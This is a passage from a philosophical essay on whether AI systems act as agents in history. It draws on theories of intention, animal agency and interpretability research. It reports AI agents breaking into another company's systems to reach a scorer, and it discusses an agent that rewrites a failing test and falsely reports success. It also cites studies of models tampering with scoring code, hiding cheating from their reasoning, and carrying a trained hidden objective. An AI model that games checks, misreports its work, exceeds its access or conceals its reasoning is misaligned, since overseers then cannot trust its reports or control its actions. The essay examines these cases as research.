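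Johnson, like Lizotte, notes that "agency" has a double meaning, because an agent can also be the instrument of someone else's purpose. He shows that we learn little from being told that somebody was an agent. Historians need to know what the person did, who helped, and what the person thought the action meant. Even if Harari's claim is true, these questions remain open for AI.

The comparison with slavery has a limit. Enslaved people had their own purposes before any slaveholder interfered with them, and slaveholders used terror to overcome those purposes. Johnson points out that terror works only on a being that can suffer. Developers, by contrast, give an AI system its purposes through training and instructions, and nobody has shown that it had earlier ones to overcome.

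### The horses at Waterloo

Historians of animals have since adopted the idea of purposive action within constraints. At Waterloo on 18 June 1815, Marshal Ney repeatedly sent thousands of French cavalry against Wellington's infantry, who had formed squares with their bayonets pointing outwards, but the cavalry didn't break a single square. John Keegan, in *The Face of Battle* (1976), attributes this partly to the horses. A horse won't gallop into an obstacle that it can neither jump nor see a way through, so the horses stopped or swerved, whatever their riders wanted. They hadn't chosen the war or the target, but we can't fully explain what happened without mentioning that they refused to charge into the squares.

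Wellington's horse, Copenhagen, carried him all day at Waterloo. The story goes that when the duke dismounted and patted him, Copenhagen kicked out and narrowly missed him. Discussing this horse in *The Torturer's Horse* (2013), the historian David Gary Shaw suggests that we can think of a horse and rider as a unit that acts together. Others try to describe the past from the animal's side. In *More-than-Human History*, Tamm and Simon (2020) cite Erica Fudge, who has asked what it was like to be a cow. She thinks historians of animals and historians of people start from much the same position, since both have to work out how someone else experienced change. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we can't know what it is like to be a bat, but Tamm and Simon note that he allowed in a footnote that we might take up the bat's point of view roughly or in part.

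The obvious objection is that the horses at Waterloo were simply afraid. Collingwood would have grouped their fear with impulse and appetite, which he considered natural processes, like the mud that also slowed the French down. But a horse differs from mud, whether or not it has reasons that a historian could think through again, because it responds to what it perceives and can learn to respond differently. Cavalry officers relied on this when they spent months getting horses used to gunfire and crowds. The objection does show that this standard needs a lower limit, since a tick also responds to what it senses, and the historians who use the standard seldom say where the limit is.

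### Guns, mosquitoes and coal

For Bruno Latour, anything that changes a state of affairs, human or not, is an actor, or an "actant", the technical term he preferred for some cases. His best-known illustration is the American argument over whether guns kill people or people kill people. Latour thought both slogans were wrong. An angry man who only means to hurt somebody may end up meaning to kill once he picks up a gun, and the gun in his hand is no longer what it was in the drawer. The gunman, a combination of man and gun, does something that neither would have done alone. Latour argued that historians who assume from the start that only people act will overlook what things contribute.

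Timothy Mitchell applied a similar approach to Egypt in "Can the Mosquito Speak?", a chapter of his book *Rule of Experts* (2002). In 1942 a mosquito that carries a severe form of malaria spread down the Nile from Sudan, and the epidemic that followed killed perhaps more than a hundred thousand people. Dams and irrigation had given the mosquito places to breed, and wartime traffic helped it travel. The war had also cut off supplies of fertiliser, so harvests were poor and people were badly fed. Nobody had planned this combination, and an account with only human actors would miss how these factors affected one another.

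Mitchell doesn't suggest that the mosquito had a plan. He is at least as interested in how people formed theirs, and so is the environmental historian Linda Nash in "The Agency of Nature or the Nature of Agency?" (2005). Nash wants historians to give up the picture of people who first form an intention in their heads and then impose it on the world, but she doesn't want to credit rivers and insects with intentions. An engineer who builds a dam, for instance, keeps changing the design as the river floods and silts up, so the river helps shape the plan. A programmer's ideas about a piece of software may likewise come partly from what an AI agent proposes, even if the agent has no thoughts.

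The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked this way of writing in "Epistemological Chicken" (1992). One of their targets was a study by Latour's colleague Michel Callon, who had described the scallops of a Breton bay almost as if they were negotiating with marine biologists over whether to attach to the biologists' collectors. Collins and Yearley asked how a sociologist could know what the scallops did except by relying on the biologists. If the biologists already have a causal account of why scallops attach, calling the scallops actors adds nothing to that account and blurs the line between what people do and what merely happens.

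Andreas Malm, a historian of fossil fuels, thinks the line between agents and other causes matters politically. In *The Progress of This Storm* (2018) he insists that agency requires intention, so coal has had enormous effects but has never acted. He had earlier argued that British cotton manufacturers adopted steam while water power was still plentiful and often cheaper, because steam let them build mills in towns, where workers were easier to find and discipline. Calling coal and the manufacturers agents in the same sense makes it harder to see that only the manufacturers chose steam. D'Oro makes the same objection to a notion of "agent" that covers yeast, the Covid-19 virus and the campaigner Greta Thunberg. On that notion, she says, humans cause global warming just as yeast causes fermentation, and nobody can be to blame.

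Latour can reply that he never claimed guns or scallops have intentions, and that a history that mentions coal can still name the mill owners. But "actant" then means anything that belongs in a complete account of causes. Almost nobody objects to complete accounts, and we still need a different word to distinguish what the mill owners did from the role of coal.

### Theorists of history on AI

Marek Tamm and Zoltán Boldizsár Simon want the study of history to include animals, plants, machines and AI, though they say they don't share every position they survey. They don't side with Harari, and they compare his story of humans becoming gods, from *Homo Deus*, with the grand schemes of human development of nineteenth-century philosophers.

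Simon later came closer to Harari's theme. In an interview published as Marino, Tamm and Simon's *How to Make Sense of the New Historical Condition?* (2023), he says that technology once served political goals but is now hard to keep "on a leash". His example is SpaceX, which pursues its own aims with money from the American space agency NASA. Because this is a case of a company escaping political control, it doesn't support the idea that machines are escaping the control of companies.

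Some recent work treats AI as a writer of history. In *Ethics for Artificial Historians* (2025), Marnie Hughes-Warrington holds that artificial historians, her term for AI systems that produce accounts of the past, don't need intentions to complete actions or solve problems. This would make Harari's claim easier to defend, but it leaves out much of what Collingwood meant by the inside of an action. A washing machine also completes its cycle without intending to, so something other than intention would have to distinguish completing an action from completing a process.

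### Six candidates and a dilemma

The three standards give different answers for the same candidates:

| Candidate | Acting from thought | Acting purposively within constraints | Making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | No | No, unless growing towards the light counts as a purpose | Yes: it changed how most people lived |
| Mosquito | No | Doubtful: it seeks blood, but mostly by fixed routines | Yes: it spread the epidemic |
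| War horse | Probably not: it acts mainly on impulse | Yes: it perceives, learns and sometimes refuses | Yes: it affected how battles went |
| Printing press | No | No | Yes: it spread the Reformation's pamphlets |
| General | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent of 2026 | Disputed: we can follow its written reasons, but they may not be its own thoughts | Yes, if a purpose that people supplied is enough | Yes: it broke into another company's systems |

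Harari's claim requires a standard of agency that people and AI meet but the printing press does not. Under Latour's standard, anything that makes a difference is an agent. AI would then be an agent in history, but so would the press, the atom bomb and the wheat that Harari described in *Sapiens*, so AI would not be the first technology to qualify.

Collingwood's standard excludes the printing press, but AI meets it only if AI systems think, in the sense of having reasons that lead them to act. To use this standard, Harari would have to explain how AI, which he says has no mind, can have such reasons, and he has no theory of this.

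### Would purpose without thought be enough?

The standard that counts the war horse as an agent fits Harari's claim best. The AI agents in the breach meet it because they kept trying other routes to the scorer, whereas a printing press does not switch to another method when one fails. The agents' goal is also part of the explanation of the event. OpenAI's carelessness explains how they were able to get out, but not why they went to Hugging Face. To explain that, a historian has to mention the scorer, much as Keegan has to mention what horses won't gallop into.

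Even so, this standard supports less than Harari claims. Horses were acting in battles thousands of years before computers existed. He can answer that he called AI the first *technology* to be an agent, and that a horse is not a technology. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, described a torpedo that steers towards its target as a purposeful machine. If purpose of that kind is enough, AI is not the first technology to be an agent. Harari could say that a torpedo has only one way of pursuing its target, while an AI agent can think up intermediate goals and drop them when they fail. That is a large difference, but one of degree, and he would have to decide how much flexibility an agent needs.

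Harari's main example, Facebook's ranking system, also supports his claim poorly, because the system is much closer to the torpedo than to the horse. He needs a single case in which a strong candidate for agency has had major consequences. The ranking system may have contributed to one of the worst crimes of the century, in Myanmar, but it is a weak candidate. The breach involved far stronger candidates but has so far had much smaller consequences.

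The standard also wouldn't show that AI has stopped being a tool, since Ney's horses remained tools of the French army all afternoon. They changed the course of the attack because they wanted to avoid running into ranks of men with bayonets, an aim their riders hadn't given them. The AI agents were mostly trying to get a passing score, an aim that came from people.

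## Whether AI systems act on intentions

The logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face contain reasons that a reader can follow. To show that the agents acted intentionally, as a burglar does, we would also have to show that those reasons were their own and that they acted on them. Anscombe and Davidson were writing about people when they tied action to reasons, but neither defined intentional action by what it feels like, so we can test whether their accounts apply to software.

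### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. The philosopher Jeff Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates this sense from two others. If a friend tells you that the canteen is serving chips and you ask why, she may reply that she saw it on the sign, which is her evidence. If you ask why the lights went out, she may tell you that a fuse blew, which is a cause. But if you ask why a man has just walked out of a lecture and she replies that he needed more coffee, she has given *his* reason for leaving.

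People can also reject the question. A man who is asked why he is standing on your hosepipe may answer that he didn't know he was. He is standing there intentionally, to look at the roses, but he isn't intentionally standing on the hose, even though both descriptions fit the same act. Philosophers therefore say that an act is intentional *under a description*.

Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. If we ask why he is moving his arm, one answer is that he is pumping water. He is pumping to fill the tank of a house, and he is filling the tank because somebody has poisoned the water and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, and he is doing it intentionally under all of them. He is also casting a shadow on a rockery and making the pump click in a rhythm, but these descriptions don't answer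 the question of why he is moving his arm.

In Anscombe's view, when we call an act intentional, we are saying that it has this order of reasons, not reporting an extra event that went on inside the person at the time. She didn't think that people settle what they intend just by announcing it. If the man knows about the poison but says that he was only doing his job, we can check that against what else he does. She was also willing to ascribe intentions to animals, even though they can't answer questions. For example, a cat that crouches and creeps towards a bird is stalking it.

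The more demanding part of her account is that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. You need to look at the board to know what a teacher is writing, but the teacher doesn't. Critics have found exceptions, such as a clerk who presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once. He may not know whether he is succeeding, yet if all ten come out, he made them intentionally. The clerk does meet a weaker requirement, reported by Speaks, that someone who acts intentionally must be doing at least *something* he believes he is doing.

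### Davidson's climber

Davidson thought that Anscombe's order of reasons left out causation. In a 1963 paper, he argued that a reason consists of a desire and a belief, and that it explains an action only if it also caused the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and know that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but if Larry went for the haircut, then according to Davidson, the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not.

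The full claim is that a person acts intentionally only if she wants to perform actions with a certain feature, believes that her action has it, and acts because of that desire and belief. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson offered this as a requirement, not a complete definition. Davidson later explained why with an example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be free of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands shake, and he lets go. His desire and belief together caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, but he dropped the other man by accident.

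The desire and belief must therefore cause the movement "in the right way", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. Some require the desire to guide the movement throughout. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a climber who meant to drop his partner would have pulled his hand free, but trembling fingers would not have adjusted. Both conditions are useful for studying machines because engineers can test for them.

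### The agent that changed the tests

Suppose an online shop has a program that takes ten per cent off the price for members. A software test runs the program with a price of £100 and checks that it returns £90. But somebody typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the program returns £110 and the test fails. An engineer tells an AI agent to fix the failing tests. The agent opens the test file, replaces 90 with 110, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass.

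We can ask Anscombe's question "Why?" about each step the agent took. It changed a number in the test file to change what the test expects, which it did to make the test pass, which it did to finish the job it was given. So far, these descriptions form a series like those of the man at the pump. But the agent also hid a fault from the engineer, misled him with its report and caused the shop to overcharge its members. Whether it did any of these things intentionally depends on facts that we can't learn from the changed file.

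The same edit could have come about in at least three ways. The agent may have judged that the program was right and the test was out of date, perhaps because it read the ten per cent as a surcharge. It would then have been correcting the test, and "fix the failing tests" sounds like an instruction to do so. Or it may have had the information that 90 was right and chosen the quickest way to make the test pass. A third possibility is that nothing in the agent represented the result. Programmers often paste a program's new output into an old test, and a model trained on their work might reproduce the habit.

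Anscombe used a shopping list to distinguish intending from believing. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the list and basket differ, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper has to change what is in the basket. A test is supposed to work like the shopper's list, but the agent treated it like the detective's, as a record to correct. This was a mistake if the agent believed that correcting the test was its job, and deceptive if it knew otherwise.

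Asking an agent about its intentions is an obvious but unreliable way to find out whether it acts on them. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had repeatedly tampered with the code that timed or scored its work, and that when researchers asked it afterwards whether the user had intended this, it answered no ten times out of ten. This suggests the model had the information it needed to recognize that the user didn't want the tampering. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a question can give a person the knowledge it asks about. Someone who hears "Why are you humming?" learns that he is humming. Similarly, a model asked whether it followed the user's intentions may only then work out that it didn't.

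The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can be incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answers into exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found a model that wrote openly about cheating on its programming tasks. When they penalised such thoughts during training, the model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it.

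A more informative test is to change the situation and see what the agent does. If the engineer locks the test file, an agent that aims to pass the test should look for another way, and might write a program that returns 90 for this one price and is wrong for every other. If the fault is very easy to fix, an agent looking for the quickest way to pass should fix it. An agent that is only repeating a habit should do neither consistently.

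Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. They altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. On a set of shorter problems, it cheated in about nine cases out of ten, but when the researchers told it to stop and report any contradiction, the rate dropped to about one in a hundred. The behaviour was thus highly sensitive to information about what the user wanted, unlike the trembling of fingers. The drop also makes the more sinister descriptions less plausible for many of these cases, because a system trying to deceive its user would be unlikely to stop when the user asked it to report problems.

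An AI agent could still have an accident like the climber's. For example, an agent might repeatedly write in its notes that deleting the tests would be easy but that it must not do so. Language models tend to repeat recent words, so these notes might make the command to delete the tests more likely. A representation of the deletion would then have caused it, but nothing would have guided the agent toward it.

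When an agent tries one approach after another until the tests pass, its behavior is most plausibly intentional under the description "making the tests pass". To say that it intentionally misled the engineer, we would need evidence that it wrote its report to make him believe something false. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading him would be intentional if the agent only had the information that he would be misled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that a man who is paid to pump water, and continues after learning that it is poisoned, poisons the household intentionally even though he doesn't intend their deaths. Anscombe thought that "I didn't care about that" was not an answer to her question "Why?" at all.

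All of this assumes that an AI agent can want a test to pass. Dennett and Searle disagreed about whether a machine can want anything.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the way to find out whether something has beliefs and desires is to try predicting its behaviour as though it did. He described three ways to predict something like a chess computer's next move. You could in principle work it out from the physics of the computer's circuits, which he called taking the physical stance. You could read its program and work through the steps, which is the design stance. Or you could take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then asking what its best move is. Against a good program, a human opponent only has time for the intentional stance. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts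 a wide variety of something's behaviour, nothing further has to be true of that thing for it to be a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

Dennett's critics replied that we can take the intentional stance towards anything. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett, who had thought of the lectern example himself, answered that we already knew it would stay put, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power, whereas they add a great deal when we predict what people will do. He imagined Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A woman on the telephone hears that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. An Earthling listening in predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martians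 reach the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, so the Earthling's success looks like a miracle to them. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's conclusion that human affairs contain real patterns that persist through all the underlying physical variation, and that we describe these patterns when we talk of beliefs and desires.

The thermostat is a harder case for Dennett, who was willing to call it a very simple believer. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who agreed with much of Dennett's view, proposed a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. On his account, attributing a want to something should unify behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical mechanism covers all of those cases and no others. Only "it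 wants food" unifies them. A thermostat has one mechanism that explains everything it does, so attributing wants to it unifies nothing. By this standard, the agent that tries several ways to get a pass is much more like the animal.

Many people have also thought that Dennett's view makes belief depend on who is watching. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) keeps Dennett's method but argues that if we can't explain a system well without beliefs and goals, that is evidence that it really has them. Physicists similarly accept that gravity exists because it explains what they observe, rather than treating it as just a convenient way to make predictions. List thinks that many AI systems already qualify as intentional agents, though he doesn't try to settle whether any of them has free will.

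In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible turn in a conversation of up to an hour. It would converse perfectly by looking up each reply. The intentional stance would predict its replies very well, but the only thinking behind them would be what its programmers had done beforehand. Such a machine is physically impossible because the list would be far too long, and language models don't work that way. But if Block's machine has no beliefs, then predicting a system's behavior well by treating it as having beliefs isn't enough to show that it has them. We also need to examine how it produces that behavior.

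Dennett's account supports most of Harari's claim. On this account, a system makes decisions if we can reliably predict its behavior from its goals and information, whether or not it is conscious. A printing press would not meet this standard, but Deep Blue did in 1997, and cheap chess computers did in the 1970s. AI agents would therefore not be the first machines to meet it, which is the same problem that the self-steering torpedo poses for Harari.

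### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle thought that no program could have beliefs merely by being a program. In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions about a story, written in Chinese, under the door. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and pushes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules does just what he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

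The characters on the sheets in Searle's Chinese room are about the story only because people outside can read them, just as a shopping list is about milk only because people can read it. Searle claimed that everything in a computer has only this derived intentionality. He also thought that we often speak *as if* things had beliefs and desires when they have none, as when a gardener says that her lawn is thirsty. For Searle, we speak in the same way when we say that a chess computer "wants" to protect its queen.

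Many of Searle's critics gave what he called the systems reply. They said the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the system, like a single region of a brain. The whole system, including the rulebook and the stacks of paper, does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a given character means "hamburger".

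Searle's answer assumes that if the man contains a system that understands, the man must understand too. That is doubtful. When one computer simulates another, the simulated machine's memory can be full while the real machine's has plenty of room. Likewise, the man's head might contain a second, Chinese-speaking mind whose thoughts he cannot access. That sounds absurd, but so does the original thought experiment, since a person working by hand would need a very long time to produce one sentence. Neither side has shown that its intuition is reliable in a case so unlike anything we know. The argument safely establishes only that one part of a system can carry out its steps without understanding what the system is doing, which is also true of neurons.

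Defenders of the robot reply accept that symbols in a closed room have no meaning of their own and propose connecting them to the world. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a hamburger would appear when a hamburger was in front of it and lead it to reach out. Searle answered that he could be sitting inside the robot's head. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed out would work the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still only be matching shapes. He also observed that defenders of the reply concede that running a program isn't enough.

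But the concession may not help him much. If connections with the world give symbols their meaning, the man inside the robot doesn't need to understand them, just as no single cell in the shopper's brain needs to know what milk is. AI agents are also less like the closed room than chatbots are. When an agent runs a command and the computer returns an error, the error comes from the thing the agent's symbols are about. This contact with the world is mostly limited to files and web pages, but files are the relevant part of the world for a task such as repairing a program.

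Dennett rejected Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argued that if our thoughts get their meaning from the purposes that natural selection gave our ancestors' brains, then human intentionality is derived too, and that of machines is no less genuine for coming from us. Searle found this incredible. He thought he plainly meant something by "hamburger", however his brain had evolved, and that the brain's biology made this possible.

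If Searle is right, Harari's slogan is false, because an AI agent would not literally decide to attack a company, just as a lawn is not literally thirsty. It would not help Harari to reply that deciding requires only intelligence. Searle later argued that a state can be a genuine belief or desire only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious, and Harari says AI lacks consciousness. Searle's argument would weaken Harari's practical warnings much less, since a machine could still break into a server by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it.

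### Do language models believe anything?

The current dispute over language models partly repeats this one. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the boldest position on Dennett's side, though with different arguments, by claiming that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question about train times. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge, that knowledge requires belief, and that a system that does things for reasons has intentions. They reject objections such as "it's just predicting the next word" because a correct account of how something works at a low level doesn't rule out abilities at a higher level.

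Cappelen and Dever are right about low-level descriptions, since a person can also be described as a lot of cells. Their first step is weaker, because a departures board also answers questions about trains, and nobody infers that it knows anything. They would reply that a board can't follow up, explain itself or change the subject. But then the range of what the system can do supports the conclusion, and the word "answered" adds very little support.

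Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more guarded in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that language models have internal representations of the world under each of the leading theories of representation, but consider it an open question whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that desires and intentions would require. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, likewise calls the evidence inconclusive. He counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, or to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals. He regards these criteria as much the same, but they can give different results, since it is very useful to describe a fictional character such as Hamlet in terms of beliefs and goals even though the character doesn't adapt to any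 environment.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, argued in 2023 that a chatbot plays roles, much as an actor plays Hamlet, and that we shouldn't mistake the character's beliefs for the system's. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it honestly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and names something that fits when the player gives up. But if the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it hadn't settled on one object beforehand. Shanahan and his colleagues describe the model as maintaining many possible characters at once, each consistent with the conversation so far.

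In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) collect the arguments against attributing minds to language models. They find no strong evidence that the models have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people ascribe to them. Fluent conversation leads people to imagine a speaker, much as a pattern of shadows can lead them to see a face. Freire and colleagues reply to Cappelen and Dever that models often become less accurate over a long conversation, and that a consistent model might only produce a more convincing illusion.

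The sceptics' most concrete complaint is that models are inconsistent. Rephrasing a question should not change a belief. Yet Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes of format that don't affect the meaning, such as different spacing or punctuation, could move one model's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points. It is hard to say what such a model believes. People are inconsistent too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 lives, 72 per cent chose it. When another group read that 400 would die under the same option, only 22 per cent chose it. But those people would all have agreed that 600 minus 200 is 400, and a change of punctuation would not have altered their choice.

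List cites a reply from Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that although engineers train a language model only to predict text, accurate beliefs might well help it do so, just as they help a traveller get from Prague to Toronto. Whether a model has beliefs is therefore largely an empirical question. Levinstein and Herrmann have also shown that this question is hard to answer. They tested methods that other researchers had proposed for detecting whether a model takes a sentence to be true, and found that just adding "not" to the sentence could make these methods fail.

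The role-play objection is weaker against AI agents than against chatbots. An actor who plays a thief and then leaves the theatre with the audience's wallets has really stolen them. Shanahan could answer that this is theft because the actor has intentions of his own, whereas a language model may have nothing behind the part. But if the character's goal controls what the system does for several hours, through hundreds of commands and several changes of plan, then it explains the behaviour as well as any goal does, even if a different opening instruction would have produced a different character. Freire and colleagues allow something similar when they define an "agentic tool" as a system with a real capacity for autonomous action whose objectives still come from people. They deny only that it needs human-like intentions.

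Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no amount of this kind of evidence can settle the matter. In his view, to mean something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold you to, as people do with one another. A language model produces sentences, but only people judge whether they are correct and answer for them, so the model has no part in this practice. This is a plausible account of promising and asserting. It fits action less well, because a cat stalking a bird hasn't committed itself to anything, and it would be odd to say that the stalking lies in an observer's judgement.

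### Looking for goals inside the models

List proposes a test for whether a state of a system produces its actions. A state passes if the system would not have acted as it did without that state, and would have acted the same way with it in other similar circumstances. My intention to vote yes passes, because I raise my hand when I have it and keep it down when I don't. The exact firing of my neurons usually fails, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised my hand. Neuroscientists can seldom switch an intention on and off, but engineers who work on neural networks can come closer, because they can read and change every number in the network.

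In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from games of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The model never saw a board or the rules, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. The researchers could read the position of the discs from the model's internal numbers, getting fewer than 2 per cent of the squares wrong. They then changed those numbers to turn a disc over in the model's version of the board. The model's predictions changed to match the altered position, even when no legal game could have led to it, so it couldn't have been recalling games from its training.

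Freire and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes read information from a network that makes no use of it. The change of prediction shows that this network was using the information. The state behaves like a belief about the board. But the model did not need a preference about who won, so the experiment shows very little about desire.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment that came closer to showing desire. They gave a language model invented documents describing 52 quirks of the programs that score such models during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these quirks, and it also exploited the rest, which it had only read about. This is hard to explain as a collection of habits, since the model had never practised the new behaviour. A simple explanation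 is Davidson's pair, in this case something like an aim of scoring well and something like a belief about what earns a high score. The researchers then asked four teams who didn't know about the training to find out what was odd about the model. Three of them discovered the aim. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, failed.

People had deliberately built that aim into the model, so the experiment shows that a model can have such a state, not that models usually do. Plans are easier to find in ordinary use. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does sums also had it write rhyming couplets. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Although it writes one word at a time, the researchers found that the idea of a rabbit was active before the second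 line began, not only when the model needed a rhyme. When they suppressed that idea, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". They tried such replacements on 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

This comes close to passing List's test, with a failure rate of almost a third. Unlike the climber's fall, the writing was also guided by the plan as it went along, because the model chose the earlier words of the line to make the planned word fit. But the plan covers fewer than ten words, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Nobody has yet traced a goal in this way through hours of work by an AI agent such as those in the breach.

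Another experiment bears on Anscombe's idea that people know what they are doing without watching themselves. An AI agent's input contains all its past steps, so it might find out what it has done by reading that record, as an outsider would. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident, which is how people reject the question "Why?". Lindsey then repeated the test but also planted the idea of bread in the model's earlier internal states. This time the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The record was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its own earlier states.

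This faintly resembles what Anscombe described, but it reflects poorly on the model, which claimed an intention that a researcher had planted. In related tests, the best models noticed a planted idea only about one time in five. Fenoglio cites this work and replies that a system can report on its own states without being answerable for anything. He is right, but Harari claims only that AI systems decide, and a system can make a decision without being answerable for it.

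If List's way of reading this evidence is correct, Harari can claim that particular AI systems make decisions without being conscious, but he can't claim this of AI in general, because each system needs its own evidence. There is some evidence for language models that plan a line of verse, and a good deal of behavioural evidence for agents that keep looking for a way to pass a test. For the Facebook ranking system that Harari relies on most, there is evidence that it estimates what people will click, but none that it plans.

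## Whether AI systems have aims of their own

An AI agent that tries one method after another to pass a test may well be acting on an intention. But engineers trained it to seek high scores, and somebody else set the test. So a defender of the instrumental view can accept that AI systems form intentions and still say that the aims behind those intentions belong to people.

Human aims come from outside too, so an outside origin alone can't show that an AI system has no aims of its own. People like sweet food because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit left more descendants. A girl whose parents play string quartets every Sunday may want to be a violinist without having chosen to want it, and nobody concludes that she has no aims of her own. Parents, unlike evolution, act on purpose, but that difference doesn't matter much. In Mele's thought experiment, a goddess designs Ernie to do one particular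 thing, and he is still the one who does it.

Developers have a kind of control that parents lack, because they can retrain a model or restore last month's version. If the girl gives up the violin for the trumpet, her parents can argue with her, but they can't restore an earlier copy of her. This control gives developers power over the system's aims, but it doesn't show that the system has none. A drug that reliably changed what people wanted would give its owner power over them, but they would still have had aims before they took it.

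People can also give an AI system an aim that none of them shares. Our taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but we now satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Training can go wrong in a similar way. In the July breach, OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, but the agents pursued a passing score by means that would have made the measurement worthless. AI systems probably already have aims of their own in the very weak sense that nobody else has those aims. A satnav with a mistyped address has an aim of its own in the same sense, because it steers towards a place where nobody wants to go.

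For the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whether a desire is someone's own depends on what they think of it. In a 1971 paper he described an addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it. Another addict might be glad of the same craving. Frankfurt's standard is hard for AI agents to meet. Some of the agents in the breach questioned whether the attack was part of their task, but there is no sign that any of them asked whether passing the test was worth wanting. Dogs don't ask that sort of question either, but a dog that steals a roast surely has an aim of its own. Frankfurt was describing what it takes to be a person, so his standard is too strict for deciding whether AI systems have aims of their own.

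### Having something at stake

A dog needs to eat, and it suffers if it doesn't. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) based a theory of agency on needs of this kind. They wanted a definition that would cover bacteria as well as people, and they set three conditions.

An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, but a living cell builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from everything else. The researchers think that most robots are more like the workplace than the cell. A robot's parts hold together, but people decide what counts as the robot and whether it is working properly.

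An agent must also be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered defining the source as whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still flying somewhere. Nor can we always find the source by measuring what influences what. For most of the way down, a man who dives off a cliff moves much like a man who falls off it. The difference is that the diver brought the fall about. In mathematical terms, the state of a system (S) and the state of its environment (E) each change in response to both:

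dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

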